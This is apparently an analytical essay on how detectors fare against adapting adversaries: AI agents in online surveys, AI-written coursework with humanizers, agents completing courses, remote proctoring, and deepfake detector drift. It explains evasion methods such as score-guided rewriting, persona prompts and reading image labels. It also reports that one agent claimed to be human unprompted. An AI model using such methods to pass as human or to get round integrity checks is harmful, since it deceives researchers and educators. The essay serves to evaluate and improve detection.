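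To raise the lower bound to 95%, a tester would need to detect all of 59 randomly chosen agents, or all of 299 to raise it to 99%. CloudResearch's 500 completions could support a strong claim if they came from hundreds of different agents, but the bound would be 74% if they came from ten.

Even the 55% bound favors Prolific, because its five agents were not a random sample. Four used well-known products whose developers had little reason to disguise them in surveys, and Prolific built the fifth. The bound also does not apply to the adaptive rate, since a person committing fraud can choose whichever agent evades detection.

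This calculation treats the detector as a black box, but its engineers may know why it works. If every practical agent must leave a certain trace in the browser, five examples could be enough to confirm that the detector finds it. That argument depends on evidence that agents must leave the trace, and Prolific has not published what its check looks for. Secrecy makes sense for a company that doesn't want to help attackers, but it means outsiders can judge the detector only by its results on the five agents.

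Much broader work now relies on that small test. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study funded by Prolific, used an automated environment check to look for agents among 5,200 respondents. It cites the check's "perfect discrimination in pilot testing" as the reason for using it. The study also used six behavioural indicators as a second line of evidence, which helps, but an unfamiliar agent that got past both the check and the indicators would have been counted as a person.

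### Whether the in-house agent could learn from the detector

Gordon calls the in-house agent crucial to the test because Prolific designed it to avoid detection. If its builders could run it against the authenticity check, see the verdicts and revise it over many rounds, its failure is evidence about an adaptive adversary and probably the most valuable result in the study. If they built it once and then ran it 25 times, it is just a fifth fixed agent. Gordon does not say which happened, and reports only that all five agents received the same prompt, which asked them to behave like humans.

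The other results suggest that the agent was not especially hard to detect. It was the only one of the five to fail the attention checks at a significant rate. It did better on the reverse shibboleths, where it gave the expected answer 87.5% of the time, compared with 68.8% for people. Gordon considers it closer to Westwood's agent than the commercial products are. That may be true of its purpose, but Westwood's agent passed the attention checks almost perfectly in the 2025 experiment.

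At CloudResearch, one team builds agents to defeat the company's detectors and is rewarded for succeeding, while another improves the defences. This is the right kind of exercise for estimating the detection rate against agents adapted to evade detection, but CloudResearch has not published how often the attacking team wins, how long it takes or how many of that team's agents were among the 500 completions. The white paper says that the system works against agents "specifically designed to evade detection" but gives no separate result for them.

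In *Proactive vs. Reactive AI Bot Detection in Survey Research*, Robinson, CloudResearch's co-chief executive, criticises rivals that claim 100% accuracy after testing "against bots they designed and controlled". His criticism also applies to CloudResearch's own white paper, since the company chose the agents it tested there.

CloudResearch has since encountered agents it did not choose. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson reports that the company caught a very small number of autonomous agents on its platforms, including a handful he found "genuinely impressive". These catches show that its detectors can catch some agents built by strangers, but they don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many others got through.

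### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who were not testing their own commercial detector have obtained more mixed results. Martherus and colleagues tested Operator in March and April 2025, several months before the dispute. Operator passed every attention check, recognised brand logos and ignored hidden questions meant to trap bots. It also claimed to be human every time, although none of the prompts told it to lie. The age and year of birth it gave matched in only 28% of runs without a persona, but in every run with one.

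Other methods reliably exposed Operator. It answered two of the three reverse shibboleths correctly every time and wrote the requested Fortran program in all but three runs. It pasted its text even when told to type it, and it connected from data-centre network addresses. But the study had no human participants, so it provides no false positive rates. The researchers acknowledge that some people might know Fortran or share a range of network addresses with the agent.

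Several of these signals looked much less reliable in later studies. The reverse shibboleths that exposed Operator caught only 47% of agent sessions in Gordon's test, and the agent in the 2025 experiment usually declined them. Operator could not type, whereas the 2025 agent was built to type one key at a time. The scoring version of reCAPTCHA failed to detect Operator but caught 96% of Prolific's agent sessions. The questions, settings and agents differed, so these comparisons can't isolate a cause, but they show how much a method's apparent reliability can depend on the tester's choice of agent.

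Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured human performance more carefully. They validated a set of tests on three agents with various prompts and on people whose identity they had verified. Of the people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed, which is a more useful benchmark than a 0% failure rate among top-rated participants. The number of agents is again small, and even detecting all three would give a lower bound of only 37% on the detection rate.

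An attacker doesn't need a leading commercial model to pass the traditional checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models on a single computer with 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. Across 600 runs on a survey they had built, all three models passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page. The runs took about three hours in total.

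The result on the image page is surprising, because these models could not process images. They read the file names and descriptions in the page's code, which revealed the answers. When Panda and colleagues replaced these labels with meaningless ones, accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. They then tried three models that could process screenshots. Two never completed the survey, but the third still did well on the image attention check and lost less accuracy on the other image questions. Hiding the labels is therefore a simple defence against text-only agents, but it already fails against at least one small model that can process images.

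All of the successful detectors so far had access to the session itself. Many researchers have only the answers, which makes detection much harder. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) built a dataset called ASURRE by adding AI responses to those from three real surveys conducted before 2020, when responses could safely be assumed to be human. In the simplest case, a model answered each question with no information about the respondent. In the hardest, an agent received a profile of a real participant, including writing style and level of English, and completed the whole survey as that person.

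Existing text detectors worked well in the simple case, where the best one on each survey reached an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. Against the persona-based agents, the best detector in each setting averaged only 0.61, not far above guessing. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie then tried a method that looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, using the length of the shortest answer, the variation in length, the similarity between questions and answers, and the number of questions answered. In a survey about mental health at work, for example, the typical person answered 2 of the 10 open questions, while the typical agent answered all 10 unless told to skip some.

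These behavioural cues raised the average AUROC to 0.75, so they carried information that the text detectors missed. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the new method caught only 15.5% of the agents' responses, compared with 4.5% for the best existing detectors.

Simple changes to the instructions reduced performance further. The average AUROC fell from 0.82 when agents followed only their personas to 0.66 when they were also told to skip some questions and write less. In a separate test, an agent tried to look natural without any data on how real participants behave. Both cues based on answer length then pointed the wrong way, but the method's AUROC fell only from 0.895 to 0.839, because the agent still answered far more questions than people did. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie left targeted attacks out of their study, so they did not measure the effect of an adversary who knows all four cues.

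## What happens when the other side adapts, the case of exams and coursework

An adversary who knows how a detector works can do much more damage than one who does not. Machine-learning researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that an AI model misclassifies them. By 2017 several teams had proposed ways to detect such inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these methods and evaded all of them. Many failed even against attacks that ignored the detector, and the rest failed against attacks tailored to them. The designers had relied on traits they believed all adversarial examples shared, but Carlini and Wagner could produce examples without those traits.

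Designers then began to attack their own defences before publishing them, though often not hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of whose designers had made some attempt at an adaptive test. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. A seller that reports failing to beat its own detector has therefore shown only that those particular attempts failed.

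Many students have a motive to evade their university's detector. They are not security researchers and rarely know how the detector works, but some detectors are open to anyone, and companies sell evasion as a service. Coursework is therefore a good place to see how far the lesson applies.

### How text detectors work

One approach measures how predictable the wording is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and AI-written text tends to consist of words to which other models also assign high probabilities. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

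perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.8. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/50, 1/4 and 1/20, it is 8,000^(1/4) ≈ 9.5. The first text is more predictable, so a perplexity-based detector would be more likely to flag it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses both perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in predictability across a text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors.

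Pangram and Originality.ai, the other two detectors in that test, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. The training, rather than a person, determines which features they use, so nobody can be sure that those features will last. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram seem to respond mostly to traces of instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, rather than to machine authorship as such. If that is right, an AI company could accidentally weaken both detectors by changing its assistant's style.

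Watermarking can only detect text from models whose developers have built it in. In a simplified version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text of the same length might contain 140, more than five standard deviations above the average and very unlikely to be chance. If the text is then rewritten and only a quarter of the original word choices survive, the expected excess falls from 40 to 10, which is within normal variation. Pangram's guide *AI Education* reports that commercial rewriting tools can remove SynthID, Google's watermark for Gemini text. Pangram sells a competing method, but the simplified example shows why the claim is plausible.

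### A writer who can check the score

A student with access to a detector can check a draft, revise it, check again and hand in only a version that passes. The university sees one text and knows nothing about the failed attempts. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of revised versions and that each revision is an independent draw. The chance that at least one of k versions passes is:

1 − 0.95^k, or 40% for 10 versions and 64% for 20

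Real revisions resemble one another, so repetition alone would help less than this. But a writer who learns from each score should do better than one who revises at random.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, calculated average prices of $0.023 per passage for Pangram and $0.057 for GPTZero, so 20 checks would cost a student between $0.46 and $1.14. However, the student may not know which detector the university uses, and a text that passes one may fail another.

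Commercial tools called "humanizers" save the writer most of this work by rewriting AI text so that detectors will label it human. How well they work depends heavily on whether the rewriting uses a detector's scores. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which rewriting guided by a detector evaded even robust detectors, while plain paraphrasing could make text easier to flag.

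*Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that plain paraphrasing also helped the defender. The researchers took 200 ChatGPT texts from each of two collections and had a small language model rewrite them. After light rewriting, every detector's AUROC was at least as high as before, apparently because the second model had added traces of its own. Heavier rewriting pushed scores towards the middle of the scale without making the texts look clearly human. A seller could truthfully say that a detector had been tested this way on paraphrased text, but the test would reveal little about how the detector performs against a student who can see the scores.

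### Commercial detectors on altered text

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large public test of these problems. It ran 12 detectors on more than 6 million texts from 11 models, with 11 kinds of deliberate alteration. At the time, the makers of many detectors on the market claimed accuracy of 99% or more. The alterations easily fooled the detectors tested, as did unfamiliar models and changes in how a model picks its words.

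Commercial detectors have improved much since then, at least on unaltered text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts in a sample from RAID and every text the researchers generated with recent models. RAID's human texts have been public since 2024, so sellers may have trained on some of them, but other tests on unaltered AI text give similar results.

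Three studies tested the same detectors on both unaltered and altered text. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed. The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different genres and AI models.

| Study and type of AI text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, unaltered | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4% |
| Jabarian and Imas, after a humanizer | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |
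| Epoch AI, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, before a humanizer | 13.5% | 38.4% | – |
| Karr and colleagues, after a humanizer | 96.6% | 96.1% | – |

Jabarian and Imas provide the best evidence that detection can still work after AI text is altered. They matched 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, with AI versions from four models, then ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT. The detector Pangram missed almost none of the longer altered passages and at most 5% in any category. GPTZero, which had done well on unaltered text, missed more than half of the altered passages in most categories. A university that compared the two detectors only on unaltered text would have seen little difference between them.

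Pangram's resilience may be partly due to its training. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who work for the company, describe a detector trained to withstand humanizers. They also trained a model specifically to defeat the detector and report that the detector remained robust. This is closer to an adaptive test than what most sellers run, although the company was testing its own product.

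Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT's default setting and did not select or revise its output according to the detectors' scores, so they did not test what happens when someone adapts to the detectors. They don't expect their results to last, because they foresee an arms race between detectors, AI models, humanizers and users. They recommend regular public audits, similar to bank stress tests.

Epoch AI's test shows that detectors can miss far more AI text even when no rewriting tool is used. The researchers asked three leading models to write about 500 words in the style of a particular author, then gave the same models a simple prompt on the same topic. Each of the three detectors missed at most 2 of the 297 passages from the simple prompt, but between 30 and 53 of the 297 imitations. Miss rates were highest for scientific writing, at 24 to 29%, compared with 1 to 5% for fiction. Pangram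 and GPTZero sometimes labelled an imitation "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting these verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

Karr and colleagues found by far the largest drop. They collected 642 published abstracts from four fields and had a Gemini model either refine each abstract or write a new one from the article. The table gives their results for abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Before humanizing, Pangram missed an average of 13.5% of the AI versions, mainly refined abstracts, and only 2.7% of the completely new ones. After the researchers ran the AI versions through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. Results for abstracts from 2013 to 2015 were much the same.

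When the model had only refined an author's own abstract, Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts and GPTZero flagged 49%. A student who asks an AI model to polish a draft, which some universities allow, could therefore be more likely to attract suspicion than one who generates the whole text and humanizes it. However, published abstracts differ from student essays, and nobody checked whether the humanized abstracts still made sense. The refining instructions also went beyond correcting grammar, so purely grammatical edits might trigger fewer flags.

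The earlier results suggest that Undetectable AI evades detection better than StealthGPT, but a later test ranked them the other way round. Wang, Zhu and Chen analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026, in which 11 humanizers each rewrote 33 AI texts and seven commercial detectors scored the results. An average score of 1 would mean that the detectors were certain the texts were human. Undetectable AI scored 0.13, the lowest of the 11, while StealthGPT scored 0.60 and the most evasive tool, WriteHuman, scored 0.96. The texts, settings, versions and detectors all differed from those in the earlier studies. The detectors may also have caught up with Undetectable AI by then, but the data can't confirm it. Humanizers evidently rank differently from one test to the next, so a detection rate against any one of them is a poor guide to the rest.

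Evasion can also damage the text. The humanizers altered at least one detail in 35 to 65% of the leaderboard texts that contained a number, name or quotation. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases rather than anyone's actual speech. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11 to 58%. In an example that Jabarian and Imas reproduce, StealthGPT added a recommendation from "The Council of Mayo Clinic" that was not in the original. A marker who checks facts might catch such an error in a text that a detector misses. However, Wang, Zhu and Chen found no reliable relationship between how well a tool evaded detectors and how many details it preserved (correlation −0.46, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08), so better evasion doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

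A journalist at Indicator came closer to behaving like an adaptive adversary. The journalist looked for weaknesses in Pangram, which advertises 99.98% accuracy, and built 588 samples around one of them. Pangram labelled 86% of the samples human. Most coursework would not resemble these samples, so the figure is not an estimate of how many essays would get through. The journalist was "relatively impressed" by how well Pangram held up overall, but a detector that is hard to fool in general can still have a weakness that one person can find in a few days.

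### What the best possible detector could achieve

When a detector fails, a better one might still have succeeded. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), tried to settle how good any detector could be. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Take any set of texts E, and let M(E) and H(E) be the probabilities that a machine text and a human text fall into it. TV is the largest difference between them over all possible sets:

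TV = max |M(E) − H(E)|

It is 0 if the two kinds of text have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Now let E be the set of texts that a detector flags. M(E) is then its detection rate and H(E) its false positive rate, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. At a false positive rate of x, the detection rate is at most x + TV, and it can never be more than 1. AUROC is the average detection rate as x goes from 0 to 1, which gives:

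AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For two values of TV, the limits are:

- TV = 0.5: AUROC ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875
- TV = 0.1: AUROC ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595

If a university accepts a false positive rate of only 1%, no detector can catch more than 51% of AI texts when the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.5, or more than 11% when it is 0.1.

The bound is a theorem, so the dispute is about how small TV is and whether it will shrink. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that TV fell as language models became more advanced, though they noted that it can stay high for watermarked text. In recent tests, Pangram caught all 297 of Epoch AI's plain passages without flagging any of the 495 human ones, which suggests that TV is still close to 1 for text from a simple prompt. Even for the imitations, a detection rate of 90% with no false positives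 implies a TV of roughly 0.9 or more.

The failures on humanized text don't prove that TV is small there, because the detectors may have missed differences that exist. Wang, Zhu and Chen provide a useful example. They compared 92 human passages from US federal agencies with 368 versions that an AI model had drafted and an open humanizer had rewritten. Binoculars, which relies on perplexity, reached an AUROC of only 0.654. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, reached 0.864 when asked who had produced the text. Rearranging the bound gives the smallest TV compatible with each score:

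TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

This gives about 0.17 for Binoculars and 0.48 for Jev on the same texts, so anyone who judged the limits of detection by Binoculars would have been far too pessimistic. Jev was still not ready for use in misconduct cases. At its ordinary threshold it wrongly flagged 24% of the human passages, and with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives it caught 57% of the rewrites.

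In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty and colleagues replied to the bound by showing that if a detector has n independent texts from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This holds however similar individual human and machine texts are, as long as their TV is not exactly zero.

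Suppose that 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts have some trait, so that TV is 0.1 for a single text. With several texts from one source, the best rule is to call the source a machine if more than half have the trait. The limits then improve as follows:

| Independent texts | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| 101 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 501 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

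The number of texts needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. If the trait were only one percentage point more common in machine texts, it would take about 100 times as many texts to reach the same total variation distance.

A social media bot that posts hundreds of messages might supply a sample of this kind, but an exam rarely does. The essays from a class of 80 come from 80 writers, so pooling them could at most show that some students had used AI. The sentences within a single essay share a subject and a style, so they are far from independent. The most promising case for detection is probably a student who hands in many short pieces during a term and uses the same tool for all of them, but even that student could write some pieces unaided or edit each one differently.

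The survey study by Wang, Mamaev and Leckie shows the gain on a small scale. Combining cues from all of a respondent's answers improved detection, but the detector still missed most agent responses at a 1% false positive rate. The bound and the reply are both correct, but the bound is more relevant to most individual essays.

### Agents that take the whole course

Universities relied on human markers to notice AI-written exam answers long before agents could sit the exam themselves. In a study published in 2024, Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised online exams in five undergraduate psychology modules at the University of Reading, using the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, missed 94% of the AI submissions. On average, these submissions earned grades half a classification higher than those of real students.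 The detection rate was about 6% before anyone had tried to adapt.

Students can use agents to cheat on the rest of a course as well as its written work. In November 2025, CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) reported that teachers at California's community colleges had found agents completing quizzes, discussions and assignments in Canvas, a learning platform. The agents log in with the student's own credentials and can appear as an ordinary Chrome browser. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* describes an agent called Einstein, whose developers advertise that it will attend lectures, write papers and take tests for the student. By August 2026, the New York Times had reported that some American students had handed entire online courses to agents, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

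Choosing assignments more strictly would not necessarily help. Constantin (2026) reports that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment the university sets.

McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* tells staff that agent activity is "currently undetectable" in learning platforms. The fingerprinting studies from 2026 got near-perfect results, but they used websites built to collect detailed records of each visit. A lecturer's course log may show little more than logins, page views and submission times. "Undetectable" therefore probably describes what lecturers can do now, but not what a platform could do if it collected more data.

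Some difficulties specific to education would remain even with better logging. The agent uses a genuine student's account, often on the student's own computer, so neither the account history nor the network address is suspicious. A student can also get the answers from an agent and enter them by hand, so the behaviour in the browser is human.

### Remote exams

Supervised online exams try to prevent cheating as well as detect it. The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* advises that a locked-down browser, which stops students from opening other software, blocks browser-based AI tools and agents even when the student is at home, while unsupervised Canvas tests are vulnerable to all of them. These are judgements about how each arrangement should work, not measured detection rates. The guide's assessment of smart glasses, which a locked browser can't block,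 is more cautious.

There is little good evidence on how often remote supervision catches people who cheat. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled test with 30 computer science students and software that automatically flags suspicious behaviour. Six students had instructions to cheat in various ways. The software flagged none of them, and a human reviewer caught one. With only six cases, the software's true detection rate could still have been as high as 39%, since at that rate it would miss all six about 5% of the time. The students were also unusually skilled with computers, and the test is now five years old. But it let the cheats choose their methods, which many larger tests of detectors do not.

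Supervision may deter students even if it seldom catches them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared how long students spent in online maths tests on word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, and on graph problems, which were harder to give to one. After the release of ChatGPT, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, with no such fall in supervised tests. This fits the idea that students used AI when unsupervised but not when supervised, although it can't show how many would have escaped detection if they had tried.

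Score gaps point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2020 study of 648 students, in which those supervised by webcam scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than earlier, unsupervised groups. Stress and other differences between terms could explain part of that gap.

The economist Roberto Serrano set a take-home midterm at Brown University in March 2026. He suspected that students had used AI, so he held the final in person. Austin (2026), in *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final*, reports an average of 96 out of 100 on the midterm and 48 on the final. Before the final, 18 of the 86 students dropped the course, and another 9 did not turn up. Of those 27, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. The two exams differed in content and conditions, so the fall in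 scores does not measure cheating precisely. Still, Serrano's midterm averages had historically been between 65 and 80, and he considered this midterm harder than usual. He learned more by changing the exam conditions, without a detector, than he could have from a probability score for each script.

Some large examiners have drawn a similar conclusion. ACCA, the international accountancy body, moved its scheduled exams into test centres from March 2026, except in countries without a test centre, over concerns about the security of remote exams. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. One student in that article said a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

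The LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools, returned to in-person testing in August 2026, with limited exceptions (Krinsky, *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*). GradPilot's *Remote LSAT Is Ending* quotes the test's organisers as saying that remote candidates made up about 40% of test takers but most of the scores withheld for investigation. The organisers were worried about organised cheating in general, not AI in particular.

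Universities are less united. After a regulator had described assessments in the sector as "not fit for purpose", Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (November 2026) reported one provost's objection that in-person exams are a poor test of students' skills.

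## What happens when the technology changes, the case of deepfakes

A detector can lose accuracy even if nobody is trying to evade it. Companies keep releasing new image and video generators because customers want more realistic results, and each release can remove the flaws a detector relied on. Deepfakes are useful for studying this drift because researchers have tested detectors on several generations of them since 2018. Deliberate evasion is a separate problem. Carlini and Farid demonstrated it for fake images in 2020, and other researchers did so for video in 2021, according to SciTechDaily.

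### What a deepfake detector learns

Developers train a detector on thousands of videos labelled real or fake. Typically, a program crops each frame around the face, and a neural network scores the crop. Training adjusts the network until fakes tend to score higher than real videos. Developers don't specify what distinguishes a fake, so the network uses whatever separates the two groups in the training data.

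Early face-swapping software generated a new face and pasted it into the original frame, where a slight difference in colour revealed the edge of the pasted area (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018, *In Ictu Oculi*). A network trained on such videos can do well by detecting this seam, even if someone has blurred it. But a modern text-to-video generator produces the whole frame at once, so there is no seam to detect. Its videos may contain plenty of other traces, which the network did not need to learn in order to detect face swaps.

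Developers normally set some videos aside for testing. This shows whether the network has merely memorised particular clips or, if the test videos show different people, particular faces. But if the same generators made the fakes in the training and test sets, the test fakes contain the traces that the network learned in training. The result is then little evidence of how well the network would detect fakes from any other generator.

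An invented example shows how the detection rate falls. A detector catches 95% of fakes from the generators in its training data and 55% of fakes from a new one. If the new generator produces a share w of the fakes in circulation, the overall detection rate is:

0.95 × (1 − w) + 0.55 × w = 0.95 − 0.40w

The rate falls to 85% when w is a quarter and to 65% when w is three quarters. If the developer repeated the original test, the detector would still score 95%. Genuine videos also change, and a new phone that smooths skin automatically, for example, could raise the false positive rate.

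### Blinking

In 2018, Li and colleagues noticed that faces made with a popular program called DeepFake rarely blinked. They traced this to the program's training photographs, which showed very few people with closed eyes. They estimated that a photo taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink, and people seldom post pictures of themselves with their eyes closed.

Li and colleagues trained a network to tell open eyes from closed ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99. That score measures how well the network recognised closed eyes, not how well it detected deepfakes. They also compared 49 real videos with 49 fakes made from them, and counted 34.1 blinks per minute in the real videos and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below a normal rate of 10 per minute. The difference is large, but all the fakes came from one program, and the comparison gives no false positive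 rate. People blink much less while reading, so a genuine newsreader might also have fallen below 10.

Abnormal blinking did not remain a reliable cue for long. Li and colleagues had warned in their first draft that sophisticated forgers could add realistic blinks. Schneier (2018), in *Detecting Fake Videos*, quotes a press report that a few weeks after posting the draft, the team received anonymous emails linking to fakes with more normal blinking. By 2023, generators no longer had this problem, according to the University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023).

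The emails suggest that some forgers were responding to the research, which would make this partly a case of evasion. But any developer who wanted lifelike faces had a reason to fix the blinking, so the cue would probably have disappeared anyway. The review *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) still lists unnatural blinking as a way to identify deepfakes. A face that never blinks is still suspicious, but normal blinking is not evidence that a video is genuine.

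### The heartbeat

Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, and blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it. The colour of a face therefore varies slightly with the pulse, too little for people to notice but enough for a camera to record. Several research teams concluded that deepfakes lose this signal. It looked like a more durable cue than blinking, because forgers can't see it and most generators aren't designed to reproduce it.

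In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with studio recordings of 12 people, some of whom wore heart monitors. They made 858 face swaps with one method and 32 with DeepFaceLive, a program for swapping faces in real time. To measure the pulse, they aligned the face across frames, tracked its average colour over 10-second windows and looked for the strongest rhythm between 42 and 180 beats per minute. They also subtracted any rhythm that appeared in the background. Their pulse estimates differed from the heart monitor readings by an average of 1.80 beats per minute for genuine videos, and by 1.85 and 3.24 for the two kinds of fake.

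The heartbeat in the fakes came from the real videos used to make them. A face swap starts from a "driver" video of a real person and keeps that person's movements and expressions. Evidently it can also keep the small colour changes from the pulse, so no developer had to add one on purpose. The heart rates in the fakes followed those in the driver videos, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the first method and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive.

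Some older fakes may have had a pulse too. Seibold and colleagues found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from KoDF, a dataset published in 2021, and they note that much of the earlier research used low-quality video. One earlier study they cite separated real videos from fakes better with rhythms of 4.68 to 15 cycles per second, much too fast for a human pulse, than with rhythms in the normal range. That detector was presumably picking up something other than a heartbeat. It may have worked well on its test videos, but if its designers were wrong about why it worked, they had no good reason to expect it to keep working as deepfakes changed.

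Blood flow is still partly usable as a cue for detecting deepfakes. Seibold and colleagues suggest looking at how it varies across the face instead of measuring one overall pulse. A detector trained on maps of this variation reached an AUROC of 0.874 in preliminary tests, although the researchers expect that attackers may try to imitate these patterns too.

How much of the pulse survives also depends on the type of fake. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, started with 198 recordings of people wearing pulse sensors. They made 594 face swaps and 594 "motion transfer" videos, in which one person's movements animate another person's face. The average error in heart rate was 3.1 beats per minute for the real videos, 5.7 for the face swaps and 12.5 for motion transfer. They then trained detectors on the pulse signal, on facial behaviour (expression, head position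 and gaze) and on both, with the following AUROCs:

| Cue | Face swaps | Motion transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Facial behaviour | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Pulse | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Facial behaviour was useless for detecting face swaps, as one would expect if a swap keeps a real person's movements. The pulse remained informative, perhaps because swaps copy it imperfectly. However, although the test videos showed people who were not in the training data, the fakes were made with the same programs as the training fakes, and such results tend to fall with a new generator. After further training on Celeb-DF-v2, an older deepfake collection, the combined detector reached 0.86. Yang and colleagues say that this does not yet establish robustness across datasets.

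### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook organised a large public deepfake detection contest that ended in 2020. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the data, which contained 104,500 fakes and about 24,000 real clips, all filmed with paid actors. The team used eight manipulation methods, but one type of face-swapping software produced most of the fakes. Different people appeared in the training and test sets. The organisers used 4,000 videos for a public ranking during the contest and a hidden set of 10,000, which included deepfakes found online, for the final ranking.

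When Facebook announced the results in June 2020, the best score was about 83% on the public test and about 65% on the hidden one. The survey *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021) reports that 2,114 teams took part and that 60% of submissions had a log loss of 0.69 or lower on the hidden set. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. A program that gave every video a 50% chance of being fake would score:

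−ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69

About 40% of the submissions therefore did worse than a program that made predictions without using the videos. Many of them probably made overconfident predictions on material unlike their training data.

Drift is not the only possible cause of the gap between the two tests. The hidden set differed from the public one in its people and footage as well as its fakes, and teams had been able to adjust their entries to improve their public scores. Dolhansky and colleagues call detection an unsolved problem, but conclude that a detector trained only on the contest's data can generalise to real deepfakes from the internet.

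A 2026 contest took more care to stop teams from adjusting to the test. According to *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organisers released the public test set 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. When they ran the leading entries on a private set that no team had seen, the ranking hardly changed. The stable ranking is good evidence that the teams had not tuned their detectors to the test, but weaker evidence about drift, since every score can fall without changing the ranking.

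### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

Most research datasets contain fakes that researchers made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead contains material that people encountered online and suspected was fake. Some came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists, and some from posts that X users flagged as possibly manipulated. It includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the material by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation.

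Chandra and colleagues tested nine well-known open-source detectors, three each for video, audio and images. The detectors had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets in their original publications, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection. The researchers report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores in their table imply about 41%. These percentages understate the loss because an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A detector that falls from 1.00 to 0.50 has lost all of its ability to tell real from fake, even though its score has fallen by only half.

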